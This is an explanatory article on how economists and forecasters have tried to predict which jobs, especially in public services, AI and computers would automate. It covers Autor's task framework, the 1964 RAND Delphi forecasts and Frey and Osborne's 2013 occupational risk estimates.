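# Why some jobs are hard to equip with AI tools: forecasts of automation and the evidence from public services

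## Tasks, jobs and the gap between what AI can do and what workers use

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. Economists, engineers and government advisers have tried since the 1960s to forecast which work machines would take over and how soon, and for much of that time they focused on factories and clerical offices. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people began asking the same question about hospital wards, classrooms, police stations and benefits offices. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on enormous amounts of text to read, write and answer questions in ordinary language. LLMs and programs that produce images, sound or computer code are called generative AI.

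Workers' use of AI tools varies widely by occupation. By one American estimate from 2024, nearly half of people in computing and mathematical jobs used them at work, compared with one in eight in personal services. Such a gap is a poor guide to what AI can and cannot do. Explaining why requires some terms, most of them from labour economics.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Labour economists usually ask whether a machine can do particular tasks within a job, rather than the whole job. In *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, Autor and Price (2013) distinguish tasks from skills. A task is a unit of activity that produces some output, while a skill belongs to the worker. A job is then a task bundle, the set of tasks that one worker does.

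Take the caseworker who decides whether people qualify for welfare payments, unemployment benefit or public housing. The US government keeps a database called O\*NET, which describes occupations by their tasks and required abilities, and most research on AI and jobs draws on it. O\*NET OnLine's *Eligibility Interviewers, Government Programs* covers about 166,800 American workers and lists 17 tasks. Eight of them give a fair picture. A caseworker

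- interviews applicants,
- checks their answers with employers and other references,
- evaluates financial data to decide whether they qualify,
- computes and authorises the payment,
- explains the rules and the applicant's legal rights,
- keeps the case records,
- investigates possible fraud,
- visits homes for housing programmes.

In the same entry, 72 percent of these workers say that repeating the same tasks is extremely important to their job, and 82 percent say this of being exact or accurate. Yet 60 percent report constant contact with other people. Classifying the whole job as automatable or not means ignoring either the repetition or the contact with people. Researchers therefore also look at within-job dispersion, which is how much the tasks in one job differ in what AI could do with them.

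Task lists have their own limits. In *GPTs are GPTs*, whose ratings of American occupations have become the standard ones, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) conceded that it is unclear whether occupations can be entirely broken down into tasks. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Exposure Scores*, arguing that a list captures whatever someone can itemise but misses judgment, trust and the connections between items. For example, a caseworker interviewing an applicant about rent might notice that the applicant cannot read the form. Handling this involves interviewing, explaining and paperwork all at once, and O\*NET has no entry for it. Task lists are still the best tool available for comparing jobs, but they are weakest where the work depends most on dealing with people.

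### Routine and non-routine work

The standard account of which tasks machines take over predates language models. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked why employers who bought computers also hired more graduates. To explain this, they distinguished routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules, from non-routine tasks, which nobody understands well enough to write such rules for.

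Whether a task counts as routine depends on whether someone can spell it out in code, and has little to do with how often or how easily people do it. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque are easy for most adults, but both counted as non-routine in 2003 because they rely on seeing and moving in ways that no one could program.

The distinction draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He observed that a thorough knowledge of the theory of the motorcar does not replace a driver's skill. People do many things well without being able to explain how, so they cannot tell a programmer how to do them. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) gives everyday examples such as telling a joke or recognising an adult's face in a baby photograph.

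Autor, Levy and Murnane combined this distinction with a second one, between manual tasks and cognitive tasks (those that involve handling information). The last column of the table uses their definitions to classify the caseworker's tasks.

| Kind of task | Examples from 2003 | Predicted effect of computers | In the caseworker's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Calculation, record-keeping | Computers largely replace workers | Computing a payment, keeping records |
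| Non-routine cognitive | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading | Computers make workers more productive | Interviewing, explaining rights, investigating fraud |
| Routine manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Computers largely replace workers | Almost nothing |
| Non-routine manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little effect either way | Getting to a home and looking round it |

A small model of production gives these predictions their logic:

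Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour, C is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of non-routine work. Routine labour and computer capital are added together in the bracket, so an employer will pay no more for a unit of routine labour than for a unit of computer capital, and the routine wage falls as computers get cheaper. Non-routine labour multiplies the bracket. One more unit of it adds β × ((L_R + C) / L_N)^(1−β) to output, which grows with every computer the firm buys. Workers who can do both kinds of task therefore have a reason to move to the non-routine kind.

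American data from 1960 to 1998 fit this account reasonably well. Autor and colleagues scored the task content of jobs on a scale where 50 was the 1960 average. By 1998 the average for non-routine interactive tasks, such as managing and persuading, had risen to 62, while the average for routine cognitive tasks had fallen to 44 after a small rise in the 1960s. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. Almost half of the estimated effect on demand for graduates came from changes within occupations, so much of the work in a job can change while its title stays the same. The tests that used figures on capital investment excluded government, which leaves a gap in the evidence on public services.

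The 2003 paper also warns that a machine need not copy everything the worker did, a point forecasters have often forgotten. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work although they could neither verify a signature nor make polite conversation. An employer can also rearrange the surroundings so that a task no longer requires flexibility, as a benefits agency does when it replaces an open interview with an online form of fixed questions.

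### From written rules to examples

Machine learning removed the need for anyone to write down the rules for a task. To build a system that reads handwriting on cheques, developers supply thousands of images along with the correct text. The system predicts the text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside it until most predictions are correct. Autor and colleagues mentioned this type of software in a 2003 footnote, as something under development that had played little part in the computer revolution up to then.

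In his 2024 essay, Autor argues that AI reverses the old pattern of computing, in which computers executed rules faultlessly but failed at tasks that required tacit knowledge. AI, he argues, picks up tacit knowledge from examples. Machines could now attempt medical diagnosis and legal writing, which the 2003 table had listed as work that computers could only support.

There is no equally simple replacement for the old test, which held that only codifiable tasks can be automated. Roughly, developers now need either many examples of the task done well or some way of scoring attempts at it. Both are plentiful for written work. They are much scarcer for lifting a frail patient out of bed, which also requires a body. This helps explain why generative AI most affects well-paid office and professional work, which earlier waves of automation affected least. Forecasters use the term "bottleneck" for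 an ability that a job needs and machines lack, and the likely bottlenecks have changed considerably since 2003.

AI's capabilities have also changed since 2024. Autor's essay described AI as untrustworthy with facts and numbers, which was true of the models at the time. By late 2026, the leading models have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make mistakes, and physical work remains much harder for machines than work on a screen. But the phrase "resists automation" does not imply that AI is weak at thinking. Caseworkers still have jobs even though the rules for housing assistance, tangled as they may be, are easier to reason about than research mathematics.

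### Can it, would it pay, is it allowed, does anyone use it

Much confusion about AI and work comes from treating four questions as one. Writing up an interview for the case record, one of the tasks on the caseworker's list, shows how they differ.

Exposure is an estimate of how much of a task or job current AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Researchers measure it in different ways. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if an LLM, or software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of a task's substantive content that current AI systems could perform. If a tool helps a worker write twice as fast, the writing task would count as fully exposed under the first definition but perhaps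 only partly under the second, so an exposure figure is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

Whether automating a task is worthwhile depends on cost. In the economists' 2003 model, the falling price of computing drives change, without any new machine ability. For the case record, the agency has to weigh the time saved on writing against the price of the software, the work of connecting it to old record systems, and the time and responsibility involved in checking what it produces. In a job where four in five workers call exactness extremely important, checking may offset much of the gain. Ledingham and colleagues note that many jobs may not be economically attractive to automate in the near future.

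Rules can also limit how staff use AI. An agency may forbid staff to put claimants' financial details into an outside system, or require a named official to sign every refusal. Ledingham and colleagues list legal and accountability requirements among the barriers between capability and use in the public sector, along with more mundane ones such as procurement and data infrastructure. A March 2026 analysis by Anthropic of how people use its Claude models includes an example from health care. The 2023 ratings classify authorising drug refills as fully exposed, and Anthropic agrees that a language model could in theory speed up the task, but it had not observed Claude doing it. The analysis does not establish the reason in this case, though it lists legal constraints, software requirements and human verification among the usual reasons for such gaps.

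Adoption means actual use of an AI tool, and the term covers two different events. In individual adoption, a worker starts using a tool, perhaps a free chatbot the employer doesn't know about. In organisational adoption, the employer introduces a tool, which staff may then ignore. Counting licences misses individual adoption, and asking workers whether they use AI is a poor way to measure organisational adoption.

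Diffusion, the spread of adoption over time across workers, jobs and organisations, has been quick but uneven. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024. About 12 percent used generative AI for their job, with national shares ranging from under 3 percent to about a quarter. In the United States, the share rose from 26 percent in late 2024 to 43 percent in early 2026, according to surveys Henseke cites.

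Henseke found that exposure strongly predicts who adopts AI, especially among workers with a university-level education, in jobs with more analysis and problem-solving, and in workplaces where employees have a say in decisions. Workplace size made no such difference. In Danish research he cites, people in highly exposed jobs who had not adopted the tools most often said it was because they needed training, and employer restrictions were another leading barrier. Ratings of what AI can do don't measure any of these factors. The European interviews took place mostly in the first half of 2024, so the percentages are dated, though the pattern of who adopts probably changes more slowly.

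An AI tool in daily use may automate work or augment it. Automation, in the strict sense, is AI doing a task in place of a worker, while augmentation is AI helping a worker who still does the task. The same software can do either. A caseworker who corrects a draft summary and signs it is using AI to augment her work, but an agency that files the summaries unread has automated the task. Exposure scores such as those of Eloundou and colleagues do not distinguish between the two.

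Automating a task also does not determine what happens to the job. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages, and an organisation can stop at any of them. If a tool saves a caseworker an hour a day, she might spend it on longer interviews, on checking more machine-written records, or on more routine reporting. Her agency might also leave the next vacancy unfilled, and her job's exposure score would be the same in all of these cases.

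## The 1964 RAND forecasts of automation

Many Americans in the 1960s expected new machines to directly end most paid work. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) gives some examples. *Time* magazine predicted that by 2000 machines would produce so much that everyone would in effect be independently wealthy. The sociologist David Riesman proposed a federal Office of Recreation to help people cope with their free time, and the dean of Washington Cathedral said automation worried him more than nuclear war.

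The RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force, studied the question more carefully. Its *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) published expert forecasts, some reaching 50 years ahead, on six subjects: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. The automation panel put dates on 25 developments, about a third of which concern public services. Most are specific enough to check roughly against what happened.

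### Four rounds of questionnaires

Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, which RAND had been developing since the late 1940s. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The procedure is meant to avoid problems common in committees, where people defer to the most eminent or persuasive member, drift towards the majority, or cling to an opinion because they have stated it publicly.

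Of roughly 150 people approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire. RAND employed 35 of them and retained another seven as consultants. The outsiders included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Engineers, physical scientists, mathematicians and economists made up three quarters of the group. The breakdown by profession has no category for doctors, lawyers, schoolteachers or civil servants, although the automation panel made forecasts about the work of all four.

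Each of the six panels received four questionnaires, about two months apart:

1. The experts suggested developments they thought possible within the next 50 years.
2. The organisers merged the suggestions into one list. For each item, every expert divided 100 percent of probability among a series of periods, and the organisers worked out the year by which that expert gave the item an even chance of having happened.
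3. The organisers announced the points on which the panel broadly agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. They put some of the disputed items to the panel again, often in new words.
4. The experts saw the majority view next to the minority's reasons, and gave the years by which they were 50 percent and 90 percent confident.

The published date for each item is the median of the experts' even-chance years, a measure that modern surveys of AI researchers also use. For computerised air traffic control, the median was 1974, and the middle half of the answers fell between the quartiles, 1970 and 1977. The quartiles show how much the experts disagreed with each other, but not how unsure any one expert was.

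Opinions converged on the four panels that dated the same items more than once. The gap between the quartiles typically shrank to five eighths of its original width, though only to about 73 percent on the automation panel. Part of this convergence came from changes to the questions. The organisers first asked the automation panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers amounted to "never". They then asked instead about a much more modest machine, one that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median answer was 1995. After they added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions, the median moved to 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000.

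The automation panel's membership also changed. Its members returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in the four rounds. Judging by the participation figures, 26 people took part, of whom four answered every round and 11 answered only one. Gordon and Helmer listed the changing membership among the faults of their study. With 19 replies in the last round, each quartile depended on the answers of about five people.

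### The forecasts for public services

Gordon and Helmer published most of the automation dates as bars on a chart and gave exact years for only a few in the text. The chart is in order of median year, so the known years set limits on the others. Office automation, for example, falls between air traffic control (1974) and automatic decision-making by management (1979). The table uses these limits where the text gives no year.

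| Forecast | Median year | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft and predicts their paths | 1974 (quartiles 1970 and 1977) | Roughly on time in busy American airspace; people still direct the traffic |
| Widespread use of simple teaching machines | Between 1974 and 1979 | The devices of the 1960s faded; computers spread through schools from the 1980s |
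| Automation of office work and services, displacing 25 percent of the workforce | Between 1974 and 1979 | Much typing and filing disappeared over several decades, without displacement on that scale by the 1970s |
| Widespread use of sophisticated teaching machines | Between 1974 and 1979 | Software that adapts to a pupil's answers is common, but came decades late and supplements the teacher |
| Automated look-up of legal information | Between 1974 and 1979 | On time |
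| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | Between 1979 and 1990 | Possible for narrow problems by the 1980s and for a wide range in the 2020s; clinicians remain responsible for diagnosis |
| Widespread use of robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | Between 1979 and 1990 | Mechanical arms lift bins and remote-controlled cameras inspect sewers, but refuse trucks still need crews |
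| Widespread use of computers in tax collection, with access to all business records | Between 1979 and 1990 | Tax agencies rely on computers, but most have no such general access |

Even if the experts had judged their chances perfectly, about half of the developments would have come after their median year. On a fairly generous reading of the table, two of the eight, air traffic control and legal look-up, arrived by then. A perfectly calibrated panel would do no better than that about one time in seven if the eight forecasts were independent. They were not independent, since several relied on the same advances in computing, and this makes bad luck a more plausible explanation for the result.

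The years by which the experts were 90 percent confident are a harder test of their forecasts. Gordon and Helmer found that these years were typically 1.8 times as far away as the years of even odds. By that ratio, the panel should have been 90 percent confident that each development it dated to the 1970s would happen by about 1991. By then, sophisticated teaching machines were not in widespread use, and office automation had not put a quarter of the workforce out of a job.

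### Machines, decisions and jobs

The panel's forecasts were most accurate for work that a computer could do by following explicit rules. Lexis, a searchable database of court decisions, went on sale in 1973. Searching stored text for a phrase is a routine cognitive task, as Autor and his colleagues later defined the term, and the main obstacles in 1964 were expensive storage and slow machines.

The panel's date for automated medical diagnosis was reasonable as a forecast of technical feasibility in one area of medicine, but far too early as a forecast of hospital use. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections. In tests it did about as well as specialists, but doctors never used it in routine care. A minority of the panel had doubted the forecast for good reasons. They wrote that some symptoms do not lend themselves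 to quantification, and that bacteria and viruses adapt, so the judgments behind an automated diagnosis would need constant revision.

Some experts also dissented on automated tax collection, expecting legal difficulties and political conservatism to delay it for decades. They were largely right about access to business records, which depends more on what legislatures permit than on what computers can process. The median dates do not reflect the dissenters' arguments, which have proved more accurate than most of those dates. Gordon and Helmer conceded that they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons and given the other experts a chance to criticise them.

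The panel misjudged machines as well as institutions. Computers that could read and answer a broad range of test questions did not appear until the 2020s, about three decades after the panel's median forecast of 1990. Automatic translation with correct grammar, which the panel expected in the 1970s, also arrived decades late. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short RAND retrospective, counts automated translators among the predictions that came true, which is fair only if the date doesn't matter. Nobody could write down complete rules for translating a sentence, and the panel had no way of knowing how long it would take to build translators that didn't need them.

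Two other panels in the same study provide indirect evidence that decisions are harder to forecast than technology. The weapons panel first estimated when each weapon could be ready if current policy continued. In the last round its members also judged how likely the government was to order a crash programme, and the precision of their forecasts, measured by how closely their answers agreed, typically fell by 30 percent. The population panel agreed much more closely about when birth control would be available than about whether people would accept it. These results measure disagreement rather than error, but they suggest that the experts found human choices harder to forecast.

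The automation panel was most clearly wrong about employment. Almost all of its members considered unemployment caused by automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Most thought that countermeasures such as retraining would prevent the worst. Gordon and Helmer themselves added that the new economy would probably need only "the very ablest people" to manage it, while large parts of the population might find no suitable work. But far more Americans had jobs in 1979 than in 1964. Office work changed, though the decline in routine cognitive tasks that Autor and his colleagues measured took decades.

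A few people at the time saw the effect of automation on jobs more clearly. One respondent objected that the level of technology has no relation to the level of employment. In another RAND paper, *Science, Technology and the Automation Explosion*, Bellman (1964) expected machines to take over routine occupations while people moved into personal services and certain professions. That is close to what happened, although Bellman too regarded the change as a serious danger to the economic and political system.

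The size of the office forecast's error depends partly on what the forecast meant. "Displacement" could refer to people who lose one job and find another, or to people who never work again, and the 25 percent could be a share of office workers or of everyone. On the loosest reading, the forecast may eventually have come true. The forecast for teaching machines is also ambiguous. The second questionnaire told experts to treat a gradual development as implemented once its effect on society was no longer negligible, but the published chart uses the phrase "widespread use". The dates for these two stages could easily be 20 years apart. One respondent complained that two people who agreed about every aspect of the technology and the politics could still give answers at opposite ends of the range because they had read the question differently.

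### Sackman's criticism and the case for Delphi

Within ten years, companies, universities and governments in several countries were using Delphi, and RAND, which had invented the method, had published an attack on it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by American psychologists' standards for questionnaires and experiments.

Sackman found that researchers had no systematic way of deciding who counted as an expert, and that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's. The 1964 study is open to the first criticism, since just over half of its respondents were RAND staff or consultants. Sackman also argued that showing people the group's answer and asking them to reconsider produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He criticised vague questions and snap judgments on complex issues. His most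 basic objection was that hardly anyone had checked Delphi results against independent facts, so nobody knew how accurate they were. He concluded that governments and companies should stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

Sackman's evidence was weaker than the tone of his sweeping recommendation suggests. He acknowledged that he had not read all the applications of Delphi, and that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven". He showed that Delphi fell short of good social science, but he did not systematically compare it with other forecasting methods, such as extrapolating trends or running simulations, so it remains unclear whether a planner in 1964 had a better option.

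Gordon and Helmer argued that governments make decisions about schools, cities and weapons that take effect decades later, so they rely on guesses about the distant future whether they admit it or not. Vague questions and doubtful expertise are problems for ordinary committees at least as much as for Delphi panels, and a committee seldom records who disagreed and why. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, described the aim as replacing "haphazard intuitive gambles" with careful analysis. Delphi was also cheap, since nobody had to bring the experts together.

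Some experimental support also came from Dalkey and Brown's (1971) *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, which compared group predictions of near-future events with group answers to almanac-style factual questions. The spread of a group's answers and the group's rating of its own knowledge were both more closely related to accuracy for the predictions than for the almanac questions. If disagreement is a warning of error, a planner can learn something useful from a Delphi summary even when its median is wrong.

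The 1964 panelists disagreed widely, which was a warning that their forecasts could be wrong. When the median date for an event was *x* years away, the quartiles lay on average at about two thirds of *x* and five thirds of *x*. For an event expected in 2000, the quartiles would be 1988 and 2024. Disagreement tracks error over a few months, but it may not do so over 36 years. No one could have run the test Sackman wanted in 1974, because most of the dates were still in the future.

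### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

A larger set of forecasts from the same decade has since been properly scored. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on work at the Hudson Institute, the research organisation Kahn had co-founded. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) used a panel of experts to judge them.

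According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight judges with backgrounds in industry and academia independently rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A 3 meant that the innovation might still happen. About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

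Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright divided the list into nine fields, including transport and infrastructure, health, materials, and defence. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, a much higher rate than in any other field. The best-rated items included cheap worldwide communication, satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive business use of computers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

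The economist John Kay argues that someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. On this view, Kahn and Wiener were right about computing because they assumed rapid progress everywhere and electronics was the field where it continued, not because they had special insight into it. Kay also observes that automated grocery and department stores became technically feasible but customers did not want them. The forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" did come true, which shows that forecasts of adoption can be right when a technology keeps getting cheaper and suits many different tasks.

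Even in computing, forecasters went wrong when they moved from single tasks to whole workplaces. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) reproduces the results of a Delphi exercise by an international association of production engineers, in which the median date for the full automation of complete manufacturing plants was 1985. The engineers were forecasting their own field only ten years ahead, in factories full of routine work, yet fully automatic plants were still the exception long after 1985.

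Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list, though elsewhere they denied that the book was meant to predict particular aspects of the future. Muehlhauser resolves this ambiguity using their second list, of 25 innovations they called less likely. They offered even-money bets on those, "give or take a factor of five", which implies a probability of up to 83 percent. Each item on the main list should therefore have been more likely than that, and at least 83 of the 100 should have come true. With so many forecasts, bad luck is a much less plausible explanation for the errors than it is for the RAND panel's eight items.

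Hit rates from different studies are hard to compare, because scores are lower when the judge is strict or the forecaster makes bold, precise claims instead of safe ones. Luu's *Futurist predictions* gives the inventor Ray Kurzweil an accuracy of 7 percent, which does not mean that Kahn and Wiener were six times better at forecasting. Albright's judges differed greatly in how many of the 100 innovations they thought had occurred, and agreed least about vaguely worded ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Muehlhauser points out that there is also no baseline, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts to rate the same list. Some of the 45 or so successes may have been obvious at the time.

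## Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking of 702 occupations

Forecasters in the 1960s asked experts to predict when inventions would arrive. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne instead ranked 702 American occupations, covering 97 percent of the country's jobs, by how likely it was that computers could take them over. They estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk, which became one of the most quoted numbers in debates about automation. Within a few years, consultants and think tanks were using their estimates to forecast job losses in British public services.

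### Three bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne used the production formula of Autor, Levy and Murnane, in which computers replace routine labour, but argued that "routine" had become too narrow a category because computers could now learn tasks such as driving from data. They thought developers could already largely automate any task for which they could gather enough examples, unless one of three engineering bottlenecks prevented it.

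One obstacle to automation was perception and manipulation. Robots struggled to identify objects in a cluttered room, handle irregularly shaped ones, and recover after dropping something. Private homes were therefore harder for them than hospitals or warehouses, which were built with room for large wheeled objects.

Frey and Osborne also considered creative intelligence hard to automate. A program can easily produce a new tune or drawing, but they argued that it is hard to define what makes one valuable clearly enough to put into code, especially since people disagree about it.

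The last was social intelligence, which people use when they negotiate, persuade or care for someone. Computers were poor at recognising emotion as it happened and worse at responding to it. They also lacked the common sense that people have but can't easily put into words. Even in typed conversation, chatbots competing for the annual Loebner Prize had failed to convince the judges that they were human.

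Frey and Osborne thought computers were unlikely to replace people within the next decade or two in jobs that relied heavily on these abilities. Like Autor and his colleagues, they noted that changing a task can sometimes remove the need for such abilities. Amazon's warehouse robots, for example, navigated using bar-code stickers on the floor.

### From 70 judgments to 702 probabilities

To apply this theory to real jobs, Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand, using O\*NET's task lists and job descriptions. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they believed that state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, simplified if necessary, and a 0 otherwise. Thirty-seven occupations got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and accountants, and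 33 got a 0, including doctors, registered nurses, lawyers and waiters.

They then picked nine O\*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks:

- for perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces and awkward positions;
- for creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts;
- for social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

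Each variable except cramped spaces measures the level of ability or knowledge that a job requires. For manual dexterity, examples are screwing in a light bulb (low), packing oranges into crates at speed (medium) and performing open-heart surgery (high).

A statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier extended the 70 labels to the full list. One can picture each occupation as a point on a map that has nine dimensions instead of two, so that jobs with similar scores lie close together. Over this map the classifier fits a smooth surface, which rises near the occupations labelled 1 and sinks near those labelled 0. The height of the surface at any point, *f*, is a hidden score for how automatable a job there would be, and a standard formula turns it into a probability:

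P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a score of 3 about 95 percent, and a score of −3 about 5 percent. A job that lies far from every labelled occupation ends up near 50 percent, because the model has no similar examples to base an estimate on. Because the surface can curve, one variable may matter only when another is high. For example, a need for persuasion might protect a job only if the job also requires some originality.

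Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while a simpler linear model scored 0.827. A score of 0.894 means that, given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the classifier gives the first a higher probability about 89 percent of the time.

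This result shows that the researchers' judgments were consistent, but not that they were correct. If they were too optimistic about machines in general, the classifier would have reproduced their optimism across all 702 occupations. The test also used only the clear cases, and the other 632 occupations were presumably harder. Some of the labels look bold in hindsight. Frey and Osborne thought that the best equipment of 2013, given enough data, could do all the work of accountants, technical writers and bus drivers, but people still worked in all three occupations in 2026.

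The classifier's results could also contradict a label, since Frey and Osborne assumed that some of their own judgments were wrong. For six of the 70 occupations, the label and the final probability were on opposite sides of 50 percent. Frey and Osborne had labelled waiters as not automatable, for example, but the classifier gave them a 94 percent probability of being automatable, presumably because their O\*NET scores resembled those of jobs labelled automatable.

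### What the 47 percent means

Frey and Osborne sorted the occupations into three groups by their probability of automation: high risk (above 70 percent), medium risk (30 to 70 percent) and low risk (below 30 percent). In 2010, the high-risk group accounted for 47 percent of employment, or about 65 million jobs, including most jobs in transport, office support and factory production. The medium-risk group accounted for 19 percent and the low-risk group for 33 percent.

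The 47 percent figure therefore depends on the 70 percent cutoff, which determines whether a job counts in full or not at all. Drivers of light delivery trucks, whose work Frey and Osborne had labelled as fully automatable, fell just outside the high-risk group at 69 percent. The caseworkers who decide on welfare and housing claims were at the cutoff.

Frey and Osborne were vaguer about timing than most people who quoted them. They described the high-risk jobs as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They also said they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. That number would depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance, none of which they modelled.

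Elsewhere, Frey and Osborne were less cautious. They suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", in which the jobs with the highest figures would go first. They expected a first wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, then a slowdown while engineers worked on perception and manipulation, and a second wave once machines had acquired creative and social intelligence. They therefore forecast an order of events and, loosely, a period, which ends in 2033. However, the fact that people still do a job does little to disprove the claim that it "could be automated".

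### Teachers, police officers and tax preparers

The appendix to the 2013 paper gives a probability of automation for every occupation. Jobs in public services, or close to them, appear at both ends of the list.

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation | Risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare social workers | 0.35% | Low |
| Elementary school teachers | 0.44% | Low |
| Secondary school teachers | 0.78% | Low |
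| Registered nurses | 0.9% | Low |
| Child, family and school social workers | 2.8% | Low |
| Police and sheriff's patrol officers | 9.8% | Low |
| Middle school teachers | 17% | Low |
| Detectives and criminal investigators | 34% | Medium |
| Court, municipal and licence clerks | 46% | Medium |
| Tax examiners, collectors and revenue agents | 93% | High |
| Tax preparers | 99% | High |

Healthcare social workers and tax preparers are useful to compare because neither job was labelled by hand, so their probabilities come entirely from the nine variables. Frey and Osborne published average scores for each risk group rather than scores for single jobs, but the averages show which variables mattered. Low-risk jobs averaged 51 for social perceptiveness and 48 for both persuasion and caring for others, while high-risk jobs averaged 37, 32 and 34. A hospital social worker has to notice that a patient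 is frightened of going home, find out why, and persuade relatives to help, so the job would score high on all three.

A tax preparer also talks to clients, but mostly to collect figures, and then applies published rules to them. The work requires little persuasion or personal care, and usually little originality. On the nine-dimensional map, the job probably lies near several that the researchers had labelled as automatable, such as accountants, credit analysts and insurance underwriters.

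Manual dexterity did much less to protect a job. It averaged 36 in high-risk jobs and only 22 in low-risk ones, because much low-paid manual work requires skilled hands but little creativity or persuasion. Dexterity mattered mainly in the medium-risk group, which includes many repair and maintenance jobs.

The exact figures are not very reliable. Middle school teachers have a 17 percent probability of automation, about 39 times the figure for elementary school teachers and 22 times that for secondary school teachers. No plausible difference in the work explains these gaps, so they must come from differences in how O\*NET rated the three jobs on the nine variables, which the classifier then magnified.

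The variables also don't record whether the law requires a person to make a decision or answer for it, a requirement that matters a great deal in public services. A police officer's power of arrest, for example, affects the ranking only to the extent that it goes together with negotiation or persuasion.

### Scoring workers instead of occupations

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that people with the same job title often do different things, and that even high-risk occupations contain tasks that are hard to automate. When they scored individual workers, they found that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9 percent, and national figures ran from 6 percent in South Korea and Estonia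 to 12 percent in Germany and Austria.

Arntz and colleagues used data from PIAAC, an international survey in which adults describe what they do at work. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each American respondent matched several of Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation. Arntz and colleagues estimated how these probabilities varied with workers' tasks, education and other characteristics. They used this relationship to choose which of the matching probabilities best suited each person, then re-estimated it, and repeated both steps until the estimates converged. They then predicted a probability for each worker and counted those at 70 percent or more. For other countries, they applied the relationship estimated from American data to local workers' answers.

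Scoring a whole occupation can put more jobs at high risk than scoring each worker's job separately. Suppose a benefits agency employs 100 clerks. Thirty only process forms, and their jobs have a 95 percent probability of automation. The other 70 also deal with upset claimants, and their jobs have a 65 percent probability. The average is 74 percent, so scoring the occupation puts all 100 jobs at high risk, while scoring each job separately puts only the 30 form processors' jobs in that group.

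The average probability in this example is 74 percent with either method. The headline number drops by 70 because those workers fall below the threshold, even though nobody's job has become safer. Scoring individuals can also raise the number, since in an occupation with an average of 60 percent it would add any workers above 70 percent. This effect may explain part of the gap between 47 and 9 percent. Statistical predictions also tend to be less extreme than the figures they are based on, which by itself would move many workers from above 90 percent to the middle of the range.

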